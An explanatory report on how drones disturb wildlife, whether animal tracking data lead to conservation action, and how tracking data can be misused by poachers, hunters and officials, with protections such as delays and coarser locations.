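A drone flown at a distance that leaves most species undisturbed may still scare off a closely related one. The University of Queensland's *Battle for the skies* (2023) describes 240 drone flights towards flocks of shorebirds. Eleven species had less than a 20% chance of taking flight when the drone was above 60 metres, but the critically endangered eastern curlew fled even from a drone at the legal height limit.

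In the largest recent field experiment on nesting birds, Velilla, Hijner and colleagues flew drones towards colonies in the Dutch Wadden Sea 1,492 times, at heights of 5 to 50 metres (*Best practice guidance for recreational and professional drones near colonial breeding birds*, 2025). They counted a colony as disturbed when more than 10% of its birds were in the air, because up to about 9% were flying even when undisturbed.

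| Species | Distance from the drone when the colony took off |
|---|---|
| Sandwich tern, common tern | More than 170 m |
| Black-headed gull | More than 160 m |
| Herring gull, lesser black-backed gull | More than 60 m |
| Great cormorant, Eurasian spoonbill | About 5 m |

Only 7.4% of the flights disturbed a colony, partly because the team flew only at greater heights after a disturbance and retested the height that had caused it only if those flights went well. A pilot who kept flying low would probably have disturbed more birds.

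Reactions can spread through a social group. Belugas in larger groups were more likely to dive suddenly when a drone flew low. In Kenya, Thomson's gazelles usually reacted first and the zebras with them followed. One nervous animal can therefore make a whole herd run, even if most of the others would have ignored the drone.

Animals often let a drone come closer when they are breeding. Birds with eggs or chicks flushed less in the meta-analysis, and in the Peruvian colonies, cormorants and pelicans with chicks reacted less than those without. The cranes, however, reacted more while nesting than afterwards. Meredith Palmer, a conservation scientist who wasn't involved in the meta-analysis, told Mongabay that a bird torn between escaping and protecting its young may be under great stress even if it stays.

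A breeding bird that does leave also risks more, because its eggs can cool and predators can reach them. Afridi and colleagues describe two species of swift in which more than 60% of birds temporarily abandoned their breeding sites when a drone flew within 40 metres. Moulting is also a sensitive period. Harbour seals reacted to drones at 150 metres while they were moulting, compared with 80 metres before the breeding season.

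### Drones and the methods they replace

A drone that frightens animals may still disturb them less than any other way of getting the data. Biologists have long counted animals from planes and helicopters, and caribou, mountain goats and feral horses have changed their behaviour in response. *Aerial surveys cause large but ephemeral decreases in bear presence* reports that survey flights on Kodiak Island in Alaska caused a large but short-lived drop in the number of brown bears at salmon streams. *A meta-analysis of the impact of drones on birds*, by Brisson-Curadeau and colleagues, notes that many studies have found that drones disturb birds less than helicopters or people counting on the ground do.

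In the Galápagos, researchers surveyed marine iguanas both by drone and from the ground. They stitched overlapping drone photographs into one picture of each colony, which works only if the animals stay still between shots. At one colony, people were counting on the ground during the flight, and the iguanas moved so much that they did not come out properly in the picture. This did not happen at colonies surveyed only from the air. The drone surveys also detected more iguanas than the ground surveys, and the researchers conclude in *Lessons learned from surveying Galápagos marine iguanas using drones* that a carefully flown drone disturbs the animals less than a ground survey.

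The study compared a drone alone with a drone and people together, since the disturbed colony had both. It also measured movement, so it would have missed a frightened iguana that stayed on its rock. But people walking through a colony come much closer than the drone did, so it would be surprising if they disturbed the animals less.

The advantage is greatest when a drone replaces capture. Collecting a whale's breath by drone avoids netting, restraining and possibly wounding the animal. Velilla and colleagues cite a study that found little or no reaction to drones in blue whales. Photographs from above can show whether a whale is thin, and some members of the panel on L95's death wanted NOAA to use them to monitor the remaining southern residents. However, a drone can't take blood, and breath samples can't replace blood tests for every purpose.

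These comparisons are for a single visit. Drones are cheap and easy to use, so a team that once walked through a colony twice a season may fly over it every week. The birds could be worse off overall even if each flight disturbs them less than a person would. If nobody would otherwise have visited, the flight only adds disturbance.

### Flight rules and hidden reactions

The two recent syntheses suggest these minimum distances:

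| Animals | Suggested minimum | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Large breeding birds, such as penguins and pelicans | 30 m away | Brisson-Curadeau and colleagues |
| Medium-sized birds, such as gulls, ducks and herons | 50 m away | Brisson-Curadeau and colleagues |
| Small birds, such as terns, shorebirds and songbirds | 70 m away | Brisson-Curadeau and colleagues |
| Land mammals | 35–80 m away | Afridi and colleagues |
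| Marine mammals | 30 m up | Afridi and colleagues |

Recommended distances are starting points, regardless of the height a flight permit allows. The terns in the Wadden Sea took off at more than twice the distance suggested for small birds. Velilla and colleagues advise using the greatest reaction distance known for the species and flying at 50 metres or higher whenever possible. For birds in the breeding season, Afridi and colleagues recommend more than 50 metres in one part of their review and at least 80 in another, so a cautious team would choose the higher figure.

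Most of the remaining advice aims to make the drone seem less like a predator. The pilot should launch well away from the animals, climb before approaching, and fly a slow, regular path to one side of them instead of dropping from above. Afridi and colleagues recommend speeds below 5 metres a second and sessions of no more than 10 to 15 minutes. One small electric drone is better than two drones or a large one with a fuel engine. The drone should stay farther away if the pictures are good enough from there. Someone should watch the animals throughout so that the pilot can turn back if they begin to move off. Researchers in the *WildDrone* project are trying to make the noise itself less disturbing.

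Most of these rules come from studies that recorded only animals' visible behaviour. Brisson-Curadeau and colleagues mainly analysed flushing, and Velilla's team did not measure stress in the body. In 2017 Mulero-Pázmány and colleagues found too little evidence on physiological responses or long-term effects to analyse either. A drone may therefore frighten birds even at a distance where they stay on their nests. The rules also don't show whether birds that tolerate flights all season raise fewer chicks.

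Researchers can look for lasting harm by comparing breeding success at colonies with and without flights. Measuring fear during a flight is harder and may require handling the animal. Ditmer's team had to anaesthetise bears and implant monitors to learn how drones affected them. The researchers acknowledged that the implants and the flights disturbed the bears, but argued the work was justified because its findings could reduce disturbance to other animals.

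## How monitoring data help animals

Tracking animals helps them only if someone acts on the results. Researchers first record something, such as a bird's route or the place where it died, and then infer something from the record, such as what is killing the birds. Someone then has to use that inference to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The decision also has to leave animals better off, and finding out whether it did usually takes more monitoring. Cooke and colleagues describe tags as useful both for identifying threats and for checking whether a conservation measure worked. Many projects stop after recording data or drawing an inference from them.

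### Hawks, pronghorn and penguins

Swainson's hawks breed in western North America, and most of them spend the northern winter in Argentina. In the mid-1990s, American biologists fitted satellite transmitters to a few hawks to find out where they went, and followed the signals to the pampas, where they found hundreds of dead hawks in the fields. Farmers had been spraying an insecticide called monocrotophos on the grasshoppers that the hawks eat. The next southern summer, researchers counted about 5,000 dead hawks and estimated that closer to 20,000 had died. Argentina restricted the chemical, its manufacturer agreed to withdraw it from the area, and officials warned farmers about it. A year later, the mass deaths had almost stopped.

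The transmitters showed the biologists where to look, but people still had to walk the fields and send carcasses to a laboratory. No districts kept spraying for comparison, but tests had already tied the deaths to the chemical, so it is hard to think of a better explanation for why the deaths stopped than the end of spraying.

Wildlife crossings on a Wyoming highway also had a measured benefit, though tags contributed less to it. Pronghorn, which look like antelope, migrate through a narrow strip of land at Trappers Point, where Highway 191 cuts across their route. Biologists had mapped the migration with collars, and the state used the tracks and records of roadkill to plan the crossings. It finished two overpasses and six underpasses in 2012, with fences to steer animals towards them, and collisions with wildlife then fell by about 80%. But the state might well have built the crossings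 in the same place without the collar data, because drivers had been hitting animals there for years and archaeologists had found that people hunted pronghorn at the same bottleneck about 6,000 years ago.

Researchers in South Africa used tags to test whether a fishing closure helped African penguins, which eat the sardines and anchovies that fishing boats catch. In 2009 the government closed the sea within 20 kilometres of St Croix Island, then the species' largest colony, to boats that net these fish. Within three months, the foraging effort of penguins carrying GPS loggers had fallen by 30%. It rose over the same period at a colony 50 kilometres away, where fishing continued. This comparison makes it more likely that the closure helped, though it covered only two colonies and a short time.

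Fishing closures around colonies can make hunting easier for penguins, but an international panel concluded in 2023 that they would probably slow the species' decline only slightly. Conservation groups argued that the government had drawn its later closures in the wrong places, and wanted boundaries based on where tracked penguins fed. They went to court, and in March 2025 a court order closed waters around six colonies for ten years. Researchers will need years of counts to tell whether the new boundaries save many penguins.

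### Where other projects stop

Most tracking studies end with an inference that somebody could use, but it helps animals only if somebody acts on it. Cooke and colleagues describe capercaillie, a large woodland grouse, that avoided mountain-bike trails in summer and ski runs in winter in Germany. A forest manager could respond by moving a trail. They also describe northern gannets that were at greater risk of hitting wind turbines when feeding than when travelling to and from the feeding grounds, because of the height at which they flew. A developer could build the turbines elsewhere. Hares with movement sensors rested more and found food more efficiently among small, varied fields than in large uniform ones, which might persuade a government to pay farmers for hedges.

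In *Evaluating Contributions of Recent Tracking-Based Animal Movement Ecology to Conservation Management*, Katzner and Arlettaz (2020) tried to measure how often researchers aim to inform a decision. They ran five literature searches for papers on "movement ecology", mostly about land animals, and added every article in the journal of that name. Of the 611 papers, they classed 66, or 11%, as research designed to solve a specific conservation problem. About half were descriptive. For example, they classed a study of where a species lives as descriptive, but a study of how its range changed in response to oil and gas drilling as aimed at a problem.

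The 11% is based on what the researchers set out to do, so it may leave out descriptive studies that park managers use and include problem-solving studies that nobody reads. The searches would also have missed applied tracking studies that never use the term "movement ecology", which took on its present meaning only in 2008. In the largest search of the wider literature, 29 of 202 papers addressed a specific problem, and 16 of those had appeared in the previous two years, which is some sign that such work was becoming more common.

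Katzner and Arlettaz blame part of the gap on the data. A GPS tag can place an animal to within metres every few minutes, but the weather models that researchers match to its track often have a resolution of 30 kilometres or more and give a new value only every few hours. Researchers may therefore learn that a bird flew on a windy day, but not what the wind was like at the ridge where someone wants to build a turbine. Errors in the track and the weather data also add up, and the number of tagged animals is often small.

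Some findings reach people who can act on them but don't lead to action for a while. *Tracking data highlight the importance of human-induced mortality for large migratory birds* (Serratosa 2024) used tracks to study where and why people cause the deaths of large birds along a migration route. In May 2025, a summary went to an intergovernmental task force on the illegal killing of birds around the Mediterranean, which was meeting in Bonn. The task force brings together officials whose governments can act on the problem, but a meeting paper doesn't commit any of them to do so.

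Other projects fail because they get no data. Barrett and colleagues write that the share of devices that never deliver data is sometimes substantial, but its size is unknown because teams seldom report their failures. Even working tags can go silent for weeks or months. In *Six years of GPS tracking Egyptian Vultures Fangueiro and Arribas*, the Vulture Conservation Foundation explains that this happens because the birds often live where there is no mobile signal. Many tags later send their stored data all at once, but some never reconnect, and the team doesn't find out whether the bird is alive.

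### Tagged animals that never appear in a paper

In *Call for a critical review of widespread use of animal tracking devices*, Arrondo and Pérez-García (2025) argue that tags have become so easy to get that people use them too lightly. They think some projects produce too little knowledge to justify catching wild animals. Their main evidence comes from tracking projects on birds of prey in the Iberian Peninsula between 1978 and 2020. The data files for a 2023 preprint of their article list each project's starting year, the number of tags it used, and whether it led to a scientific publication, "grey literature" such as reports outside journals, or nothing.

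Arrondo and Pérez-García found that the scientific output of tracking projects fell over time, and that the number of tags a project used was a good predictor of whether it would produce any. A growing share of projects on Movebank, an animal-tracking database, used fewer than ten tags. The 29 tracking experts they questioned believed that a significant proportion of projects never led to a scientific publication.

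Barrett and colleagues conclude that most tagged animals have contributed to no scientific publication. The share of projects without a publication is presumably even higher, since larger projects were more likely to produce one.

These findings come mainly from one group of birds in one region, and the experts were giving their opinions. The decline may partly reflect the delay before results are published. A tag can transmit for years before anyone analyses the data, and a project that began in 2020 had only about three years to publish before the data files appeared in September 2023. The decline could also reflect a change in who tags birds. If park authorities and conservation groups now do more of the tagging, there would probably be fewer papers even if every project were useful.

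Barrett and colleagues make a similar reply, objecting that counting publications overlooks how tags help monitoring and management. For example, the LIFE Aegypius Return project works to restore the cinereous vulture in Portugal and western Spain. It keeps some birds in an aviary at the release site before freeing them. *Annual report on soft-releases and movements of tagged Cinereous Vultures* (Matos, Guilherme and colleagues, 2024) covers these birds but was not published in a scientific journal. If the birds from one aviary settle nearby and those from another disappear, the project can change its next releases without waiting for a journal to accept an article.

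The reply works only for data that somebody uses. Data that no manager looks at do as little for vultures as an unpublished thesis. Barrett and colleagues accept that it is reasonable to ask what a team expects to achieve by tagging animals, whether or not it plans to publish. Any project can say that it "may help management", so a project that makes this claim should be able to say which manager will use the data and for what decision.

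Publishing the data also means that other researchers may not need to tag more animals. Cooke and colleagues count shared archives such as Movebank as a form of reduction, one of the three Rs. Barrett and colleagues propose making data reuse a separate principle and having teams look for existing data before they catch any animals. A team tracking vultures can deposit its data for others to use even if it never writes a paper.

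### What a fact is worth to a decision

Decision theorists have a way of measuring how much it would help to know something before acting. They call it the value of information:

**value of information = expected result of deciding after learning the facts − expected result of the best decision made now**

The expected result is the average over the possibilities, with each one weighted by its probability.

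Suppose a deer population is declining, and the cause is equally likely to be disease or traffic. The wildlife agency can afford to vaccinate the deer or fence the road, but not both. The right remedy would save 40 animals and the wrong one would save none.

| Choice | Saved if the cause is disease | Saved if the cause is traffic | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinate now | 40 | 0 | 20 |
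| Fence now | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| Learn the cause, then choose | 40 | 40 | 40 |

By identifying the cause, the study lets the agency save 40 animals, 20 more than it would save on average by guessing. If the agency would build the fence whatever the study found, perhaps because its money comes from the roads budget, the study makes no difference, and the expected number saved is 20 with or without it.

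A study is also less valuable when the agency already has a good idea of the answer. If it is 90% sure that traffic is to blame, building the fence now saves an expected 36 animals, and knowing the cause for certain would add only four. A study can also get the answer wrong, which lowers its value. In the original example, a study that identifies the true cause 80% of the time would raise the expected number saved to 32, a gain of 12.

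The decline may also continue while the researchers collect data. If the right remedy then saves only 30 deer, even a perfect study brings a net gain of just ten deer, minus any that die during capture. This calculation leaves out what the surviving tagged deer go through.

By this measure, the hawk transmitters were very valuable, because the biologists had not known where to look for the danger, and the Argentine government and the manufacturer could both do something about it. The collars at Trappers Point probably added less, because the carcasses already showed where pronghorn were being hit. Tracking vultures for another year to show that power lines kill them would do little for the birds if the electricity company already knew which pylons were dangerous and had refused to insulate them.

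The hawks also show the weakness of the method. The biologists wanted to know where the birds spent the winter, not to compare two remedies for pesticide poisoning, and they would have found it very hard to estimate the value of the answer beforehand. Exploratory research is sometimes useful in this way. But a team can say of any project that something useful might turn up, so that defence doesn't help anyone choose between projects. A team can at least say which decisions its results could plausibly change, and who would make them.

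### Benefits to the tagged animal

Some tagged animals benefit from being tracked, most simply when the data lead to a rescue. If an animal's position stops changing, or a bird is on the ground when it should be flying, rescuers can arrive within hours. In *Technology and monitoring in the service of Cinereous Vulture conservation*, the Vulture Conservation Foundation describes how the LIFE Aegypius Return teams rescued two tagged chicks in one summer. One of them, Medronho, had left its nest at Herdade da Contenda in southern Portugal too early. The foundation warns that not all such cases end well.

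A foundation that tags vultures reports that half of one group of birds could be released again, and that most would probably not have been found in time without a GPS tag. This is the foundation's own judgement, and there were no untagged birds for comparison, but it is plausible because an injured vulture in a remote valley is very hard to find. The benefit depends on a working tag, a phone signal, and someone who is watching the data and can reach the bird. If a logger stores its data until a researcher recovers it, the data arrive too late to help the bird.

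A tag could also protect an animal by discouraging people from killing it. The best evidence comes from wolverines in Norway. *GPS collars have an apparent positive effect on the survival of a large carnivore* (2021), by Milleret, Bischof and colleagues, compared wolverines with and without collars. Researchers had caught 43 wolverines from helicopters between 2010 and 2015 and fitted them with GPS collars. The study avoided the common problem of having to catch the untagged animals too, because the Norwegian and Swedish authorities already collected droppings, urine and hair from the snow every winter, and DNA from these samples identified individuals. The study used 4,989 samples from 1,036 wolverines, including the collared ones.

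An animal that stops appearing in the samples may have died, moved away or been missed. Milleret and colleagues therefore used a version of spatial capture–recapture, the method that camera-trap researchers use to count animals they can identify. They modelled the population from one winter to the next, estimating survival, movement and the chance of detection together. The model allowed for collared animals being easier or harder to detect than others. Because the authorities recorded every wolverine killed in a legal cull, the model could also separate those deaths from the rest.

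The table gives the estimated chance of dying between one winter's sampling and the next for males in the northern study area.

| Cause of death | With collar | Without collar | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cull | 7% | 10% | 3 (−2 to 11) |
| Any other cause | 12% | 25% | 13 (2 to 26) |
| All causes | 19% | 35% | 16 (4 to 30) |

Most of the gap comes from deaths outside the legal cull. The causes include disease, starvation, fights, traffic and poaching, which the model could not separate. Milleret and colleagues suspect poaching, because they know of no way that a collar could help a wolverine find food or avoid disease. A poacher may leave a collared animal alone because its death is more likely to be noticed. Farmers and reindeer herders may also have had a financial reason to spare collared animals. Norway bases compensation for lost livestock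 on the number of documented kills, and researchers were using the collars to find kills.

Because the study was not an experiment, the collared wolverines may have differed from the others in some way that helped them survive. Age probably doesn't explain the gap. About 41% of the collared animals were one-year-olds, compared with an expected 29% in the population, and young wolverines usually die at a higher rate. Only 43 animals were collared, so the benefit could be as small as four percentage points. Researchers confirmed only two cases of poaching among the dead animals they recovered, though poachers have good reason to hide bodies.

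If the effect is real, it may outweigh the danger of capture for an average wolverine. That danger was 2.8% per capture in the Scandinavian records. But the protection lasts only as long as the collar, usually between six months and two years. It also depends on local people knowing about the collars and caring about the consequences. A poacher who spares a collared wolverine might shoot one without a collar instead, in which case the population gains less than the collared animals do, or nothing.

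If collars deter poachers, a biologist who estimates poaching from collared animals will underestimate it. An agency could then set the quota for the legal cull too high.

### Benefits to the species and to others

Nearly all the hawks that Argentina's pesticide rules saved were untagged. A tagged animal's behaviour can also help other species. Vultures find dead animals quickly, so a cluster of GPS positions on the ground may lead a ranger to a poisoned or illegally shot animal. The Vulture Conservation Foundation says that nobody can visit every feeding site. It describes a 2025 study that set out a protocol for detecting poaching from the tracks and compiled cases from Portugal, Spain, Bulgaria and the Czech Republic. Removing a poisoned carcass can save other vultures, and perhaps the tagged one if it returns.

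Tracking scavengers can help the authorities more than the animals. In *Sentinel wildlife*, Mateo Tomás describes how researchers followed GPS-tracked wolves and vultures to 489 livestock carcasses in Spain and Portugal, to see whether tracking could help check that farmers were obeying the rules on disposing of dead livestock. Better compliance may protect public health, but whether it helps vultures depends on the rules, because vultures lose food when farmers remove carcasses.

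Some monitoring is mainly for people, such as the use of tagged Antarctic seals to collect ocean data. In Australia, receivers near some beaches detect tagged sharks and alert lifeguards and the public. In New South Wales, contractors catch the sharks on baited hooks, tag them and release them farther out to sea. Swimmers get most of the benefit. Sharks might also benefit if the warnings reduce public support for nets and culls, but the receivers can't detect untagged sharks, so they are unlikely to replace other measures entirely.

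Elephant collars are among the few tags that can protect both people and the animals wearing them. In parts of Kenya, a collar can trigger a message to rangers when an elephant crosses a virtual boundary near farmland, so they can drive it away before it reaches the crops. The farmer keeps the harvest, and the elephant is less likely to be speared or shot, although being chased off by a vehicle is unpleasant for it.

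### Tags as a measure of welfare

Conservation decisions usually aim to keep more animals alive, but some researchers want to use tags to find out how well the animals are living. Beaulieu and Masilkova (2024) make the fullest case for this in *Plugging biologging into animal welfare*. Beaulieu works for Wild Animal Initiative, a non-profit that promotes research on the welfare of wild animals. In *For worse and for better*, Beaulieu admits that the proposal may look paradoxical or even unethical, since capture and tagging can reduce an animal's welfare.

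A vet can examine a farm animal every day, but a wild animal may be underwater, underground or hundreds of kilometres away, so researchers need instruments to assess its welfare. Tags already record movement, posture and heart rate, which can all help show how an animal is faring, and they keep recording as conditions change. Beaulieu and Masilkova judged tagging against the criteria that animal welfare scientists recommend for any welfare assessment. They concluded that tags would make assessments in the wild more feasible, complete and informative.

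Several studies cited by Cooke and colleagues show how monitoring data might help animals, though the studies were not necessarily about welfare. Heart-rate loggers showed that walkers and horse riders significantly raised the heart rates of two species of hoofed mammal. Light sensors on blackbirds in Munich showed that street lighting lengthened the day as the birds perceived it. The heart-rate result could give a park a reason to move a path, even if a count of survivors showed no deaths and a stable population.

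Beaulieu and Masilkova find that the method has problems with validity, representativeness and disturbance. A measurement is valid if it reflects welfare. A racing heart may mean that an animal is terrified, or that it is running, mating or playing. The bears whose hearts raced under a drone were probably frightened, since they were hardly moving. Nobody is watching the animals during most recordings, so researchers first have to test which patterns go with good and bad states. Beaulieu thinks tags could help with this testing as well as benefit from it.

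Tagged animals may not be representative of wild animals in general. Very small animals can't carry most devices, and the animals that biologists catch may be bolder, weaker or hungrier than average. This matters more for welfare than for many other questions, because most wild animals are small and many die young. Data from adult deer and albatrosses could therefore make wild animal welfare look much better than it is. Beaulieu wants researchers to study more than mammals and birds.

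Disturbance is the hardest of the three to overcome, because the tag may change what it measures. If a harness chafes, the logger's data include the effects of that irritation. Comparing the same animal in two situations helps, since a constant irritation affects both, but it can't show how the animal would have felt without the harness. Beaulieu is optimistic that using smaller devices, attaching them without capturing the animal and downloading data remotely will reduce the problem. Each of these would make tagging gentler, but researchers would still need to check their results against untagged animals.

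A literature review cited by Beaulieu found that biologging studies rarely assess welfare explicitly and that welfare studies rarely use biologging. Beaulieu attributes this partly to the limits of the method, and he and Masilkova also point to a difference in outlook. A wildlife biologist may see a raised heart rate as a use of energy that could affect breeding, while a welfare scientist asks what it was like for the animal. Both can use the same recording, so archives may already hold some of the data needed to study wild animals' welfare, and researchers could start there without catching another animal.

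## How monitoring data can harm animals and people

Poachers could use GPS data to find healthy vultures, just as rescuers use it to find injured ones. In *A Novel Framework to Protect Animal Data in a World of Ecosurveillance*, Lennox, Harcourt and colleagues (2020) could cite only a few reports of people misusing tracking data, and they expected few projects to be high-risk. The true number of cases may be higher, because researchers and equipment makers often have an interest in underreporting abuse, according to FECPL's *Unnatural Surveillance*. There is more evidence about the people wildlife cameras photograph.

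### How outsiders get location data

The simplest way to find a tagged animal is to follow the signal from its tag. An ordinary radio tag broadcasts on a set frequency, so anyone with a receiver tuned to it can do this. Lennox and colleagues rated how easily an outsider could intercept data from each type of tag.

| Tag | What an outsider would need | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Radio transmitter | A receiver costing $500–1,000 | High |
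| Acoustic transmitter, used underwater | A receiver costing about $2,000 | High |
| Satellite or mobile-phone tag | Access to the account, or an expensive direction finder | Low |
| Light-recording logger | The tag itself | Low |
| Electronic chip under the skin | A reader, usually within a metre | Low |

These ratings cover only interception. The type of tag makes no difference once a researcher has published the positions in an open database or on a map.

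Satellite tags usually send their positions to an online account, which a thief could also target. Stealing a researcher's password would take much less skill than breaking a tag's encryption. One technical expert in Africa told Trellis that hacking a GPS tag's signal would take extremely advanced knowledge and equipment, and that he knew of no cases on the continent. However, he sells these tags for rhinos and elephants, so he has a reason to be reassuring.

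People often don't need to steal location data, because it is already public. Wlach reports that poachers targeted more than 20 species of reptile only months after biologists had described them in journals. The Australian ecologists David Lindenmayer and Ben Scheele explain in an article for the World Economic Forum (2017) that biologists in New South Wales have to enter the location of every species they find during surveys in an online wildlife atlas. After the two published their data on the endangered pink-tailed worm-lizard, landowners who worked with them began to find trespassers who had searched online atlases for the sites.

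Hobbyists publish locations too. The writer Adam Welz told The World (2017) that anyone who thinks they have seen an ivory-billed woodpecker, which may be extinct, should tell a credible expert. He said they may not want to post the sighting on eBird, an online database for birdwatchers. People who follow up such posts can do harm even if they only want a photograph. *An expanded role for animal privacy and relational ethics* (Kaehrle, Rubel and Streiffer, 2025) describes photographers who shook or hit trees so that roosting owls would open their eyes. Others played recorded calls near a pair of barred owls until the birds abandoned their nest. These stories come from email lists, so they don't show how common the problem is.

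People can also seek tracking data through public-records laws. In Minnesota, some anglers petitioned for data on the movements of tagged northern pike to help them catch the fish. They argued that the public had paid for the study and should be able to see the data. They failed, but Wlach notes that US federal and state records laws give legal access to a great deal of information about wildlife.

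How useful a location is to an outsider depends on how old the record is and on the animal. A position from last month is little help in finding a wolf, but it may lead a collector to a lizard that lives under the same rocks all year. This may explain why experts disagree about the main danger. Experts who spoke to Trellis worried most about open databases of species records. Lennox and colleagues, writing about tracked animals, thought the risk was highest in the field, where someone can pick up a tag's signal directly.

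### The tiger, the wolves and the banned receivers

The standard example of "cyber-poaching" is an attempt to hack the tracking data of a collared Bengal tiger in India in 2013. Accounts differ on whether anyone got the data. *Troubling issues at the frontier of animal tracking for conservation and management* (Cooke, Nguyen and colleagues, 2017) calls the hacking attempts unsuccessful, and Wlach says only that an unidentified person tried to get access. But beSpacific's *Species at risk as poachers exploit online research data*, quoting Yale Environment 360, reports that hackers "apparently successfully accessed" the data. Both versions could be partly right if someone got into an account but could not read the positions. Nobody identified the hacker, so it isn't clear that a poacher was involved. The case is good evidence that people try to access tracking data without permission, but it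 does little to show that they use the data to kill tigers.

The research collars on Yellowstone's wolves sent out ordinary radio signals, which made the wolves an easier target for hunters near the park. Hunters shared tips on using the signals to find wolves, and Cooke and colleagues report that websites run by some anti-wolf groups suggested ways to work out the tag codes. Hunters have killed many collared wolves that roamed outside the park, but according to an article quoted by beSpacific, nobody has caught a hunter tracking a signal. Hunters would shoot some collared wolves by chance, so a better test of whether they use the signals would compare the death rates of collared and uncollared wolves that leave the park.

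In 2016 Parks Canada banned the use of radio receivers in three national parks after it suspected photographers of using them to find wildlife. Cooke and colleagues, who discuss the ban in Banff, state as fact that photographers had done so. Even if photographers mean no harm, an animal that people keep approaching can lose its wariness. It may then come into conflict with people, and officials may kill it. Lennox and colleagues doubt that anyone can generally keep receivers from the public, and think encrypting the signals would be more efficient.

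### Tagged sharks in Western Australia

In Western Australia, officials used tracking data against an animal. Researchers had tagged white sharks to study their movements and help plan conservation. The state's beach warning system also used the tags. The state's Department of Fisheries lists the receiver at Warnbro Sound, south of Perth, among the most active in its satellite-linked network.

On 19 December 2014, the department decided to catch and remove a tagged white shark at Warnbro Sound. SharkSmart's official notice, *Shark threat at Warnbro Sound prompts action* (2014), explains that the department had monitored the shark since late November. The shark had begun visiting more often during the day, as warm weather and school holidays were bringing more people into the water. Officials had already closed the beach and issued warnings. Three days after the decision, they withdrew the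 capture order because the shark was visiting less often by day, according to SharkSmart's *Shark capture order rescinded* (2014).

The surfing site The Inertia reported that the shark had escaped to deeper water. Receivers had detected it 253 times in two months, and it had probably come to feed on spawning snapper. Officials used tag data to order the shark's removal but did not catch it. Cooke and colleagues make a stronger claim, that people used such data to locate and kill tagged sharks. They cite a 2015 article but give no details of a shark that died, and the Warnbro notices don't support the claim.

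Rick Fletcher, the official who gave the order, later denied that the department would order a shark caught because of tag detections alone. In a Guardian report reproduced by ICSF, the Greens politician Lynn MacLaren said the Warnbro order contradicted this. The department had also considered the holidays and the weather, and had sent boats to investigate. But it could hardly have followed this shark's visits for nearly a month without the tag, and it would have been much less likely to order the capture of an untagged shark feeding on the same snapper.

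The researchers could not have prevented this by guarding their passwords. According to Cooke and colleagues, the research permits required that the issuing agency have access to the data.

False tracking data can also do harm. Taipei Times (2021) reported that Western Australian police had charged a man with stealing a tag from a white shark, which he had caught by accident and released alive. He allegedly used the tag to set off false shark warnings around Albany between 13 August and 4 September. Those warnings misled swimmers, but false data could put animals at risk too. Some marine protected areas have boundaries that move with the animals, and Cooke and colleagues warn that corrupted tracking data could expose the animals to ships or fishing. They also describe how a saboteur could copy tag codes or put out so many acoustic tags that a receiver could no longer tell them apart, and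 they expect such attacks but don't report any.

### Judas animals

Some wildlife agencies collar animals to find and kill others. They release a collared member of a social species, called a Judas animal, so that it will join others of its kind. Shooters follow the signal and kill its companions, but usually spare the Judas animal so that it can find another group. The method is most useful near the end of an eradication, when the last animals are scattered and wary. If the shooters miss a few, the population can recover.

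The best-known programme took place in the Galápagos, where introduced goats had stripped the vegetation that giant tortoises rely on for food and shade. By 2006, Project Isabela had removed more than 140,000 goats from Santiago and northern Isabela. It used hundreds of Judas goats, many of them sterilised so they would not breed, to find the survivors. The conservation rationale was that the islands' plants and tortoises could not recover while any breeding goats remained.

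A Judas goat gets no benefit from its collar. It goes through capture and sometimes surgery, loses its companions each time the shooters come, and is a target once the work is done. The project uses the data as intended, so better security would not help the goats. Any justification has to come from the benefit to the tortoises and plants.

Private individuals could also use tagged animals to find and kill others. Lennox and colleagues give the hypothetical example of livestock farmers who collar one animal to locate others they regard as pests. Cooke and colleagues point out that the cost of tags may not deter such people. One tagged animal is enough to lead a hunter to a group, while a researcher may need dozens for a reliable result.

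### The dispute over publishing

In "Do Not Publish", a 2017 paper in *Science*, Lindenmayer and Scheele proposed that researchers weigh the risks and benefits before publishing sensitive information about rare and endangered species. They had also learned from cases of trespassing that publication can harm landowners, who may then stop letting biologists onto their land.

Andrew Lowe and colleagues replied in *Science* with "Publish Openly But Responsibly", arguing that researchers already had adequate procedures for publishing sensitive data securely. The two sides were closer than the papers' titles suggest, since a secure procedure may also involve hiding a location. They disagreed mainly over whether existing procedures worked well enough.

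The worm-lizard case counts against Lowe's side, because the biologists had followed the state's rules and trespassers still came. But it could equally support hiding the lizard's exact location in the atlas while still publishing other records. Secrecy can also harm animals, because a planner who doesn't know about a colony can't route a road around it. It also prevents researchers from finding and reusing data.

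Lennox and colleagues would make open access the default for tracking data and require a risk assessment before anyone restricts it. This seems right for most tracked animals, which are hard to reach, move around a lot or have little value to a poacher. Lindenmayer and Scheele's caution about open access makes more sense for a lizard that lives on a single hillside and is sought by collectors.

### Delay, coarser locations and restricted access

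Kaehrle and colleagues report that the conservation group Save the Elephants gives officials the live locations of tracked elephants to help prevent poaching, but delays public release by several months. They defend limits like this partly as a way to protect the elephants' privacy, though the risk of poaching alone would justify them.

Delaying publication of an elephant's track by a few months hides where the elephant is now, but the track may still show which waterholes or crossing points it uses every year. A delay therefore protects animals with fixed habits less well. Restricting access to live data works only if everyone with access is trustworthy. Lennox and colleagues suggest limiting what a government does with a researcher's data through a written agreement or legal protection for the animals.

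Archives use longer delays, known as embargoes. In 2019 the Ocean Tracking Network, which archives data from tagged aquatic animals, allowed embargoes until two years after the end of a tag's expected life. Australia's ocean observing system allowed three years for acoustic data but released satellite-tag data in real time by default. It gave most of its embargoes to students who needed time to publish their results. An embargo set to give students that time may be too short to protect an animal that poachers will still want in ten years. The International Union for Conservation of Nature could withhold the locations of some threatened species indefinitely.

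Databases can also publish less precise locations. HerpMapper, a platform for reptile and amphibian sightings, shows the public only the county. eBird can hide records of sensitive species or show them in areas as large as 400 square kilometres. Areas that large are too vague for finding a nest but precise enough for mapping the species' range.

Another option is to add a random error to each location, but someone with many records of the same place can average much of the error away. If the errors are independent:

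**error of the average = error of one location ÷ √(number of locations)**

If a tagged bird sends 100 positions from its nest and the researcher shifts each one at random by about a kilometre, the average of the shifted positions would typically be only about 100 metres from the nest. Assigning every position to the same large grid square avoids this problem because repeated records add no detail.

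Removing names, a common way to protect people's data, does little for animals. Lennox and colleagues point out that an animal's identity rarely matters to someone who wants to misuse the data, such as a poacher looking for any rhino. Hiding the species is more useful, because someone who picks up a signal then can't tell whether it comes from a rhino or an antelope.

### People photographed by wildlife cameras

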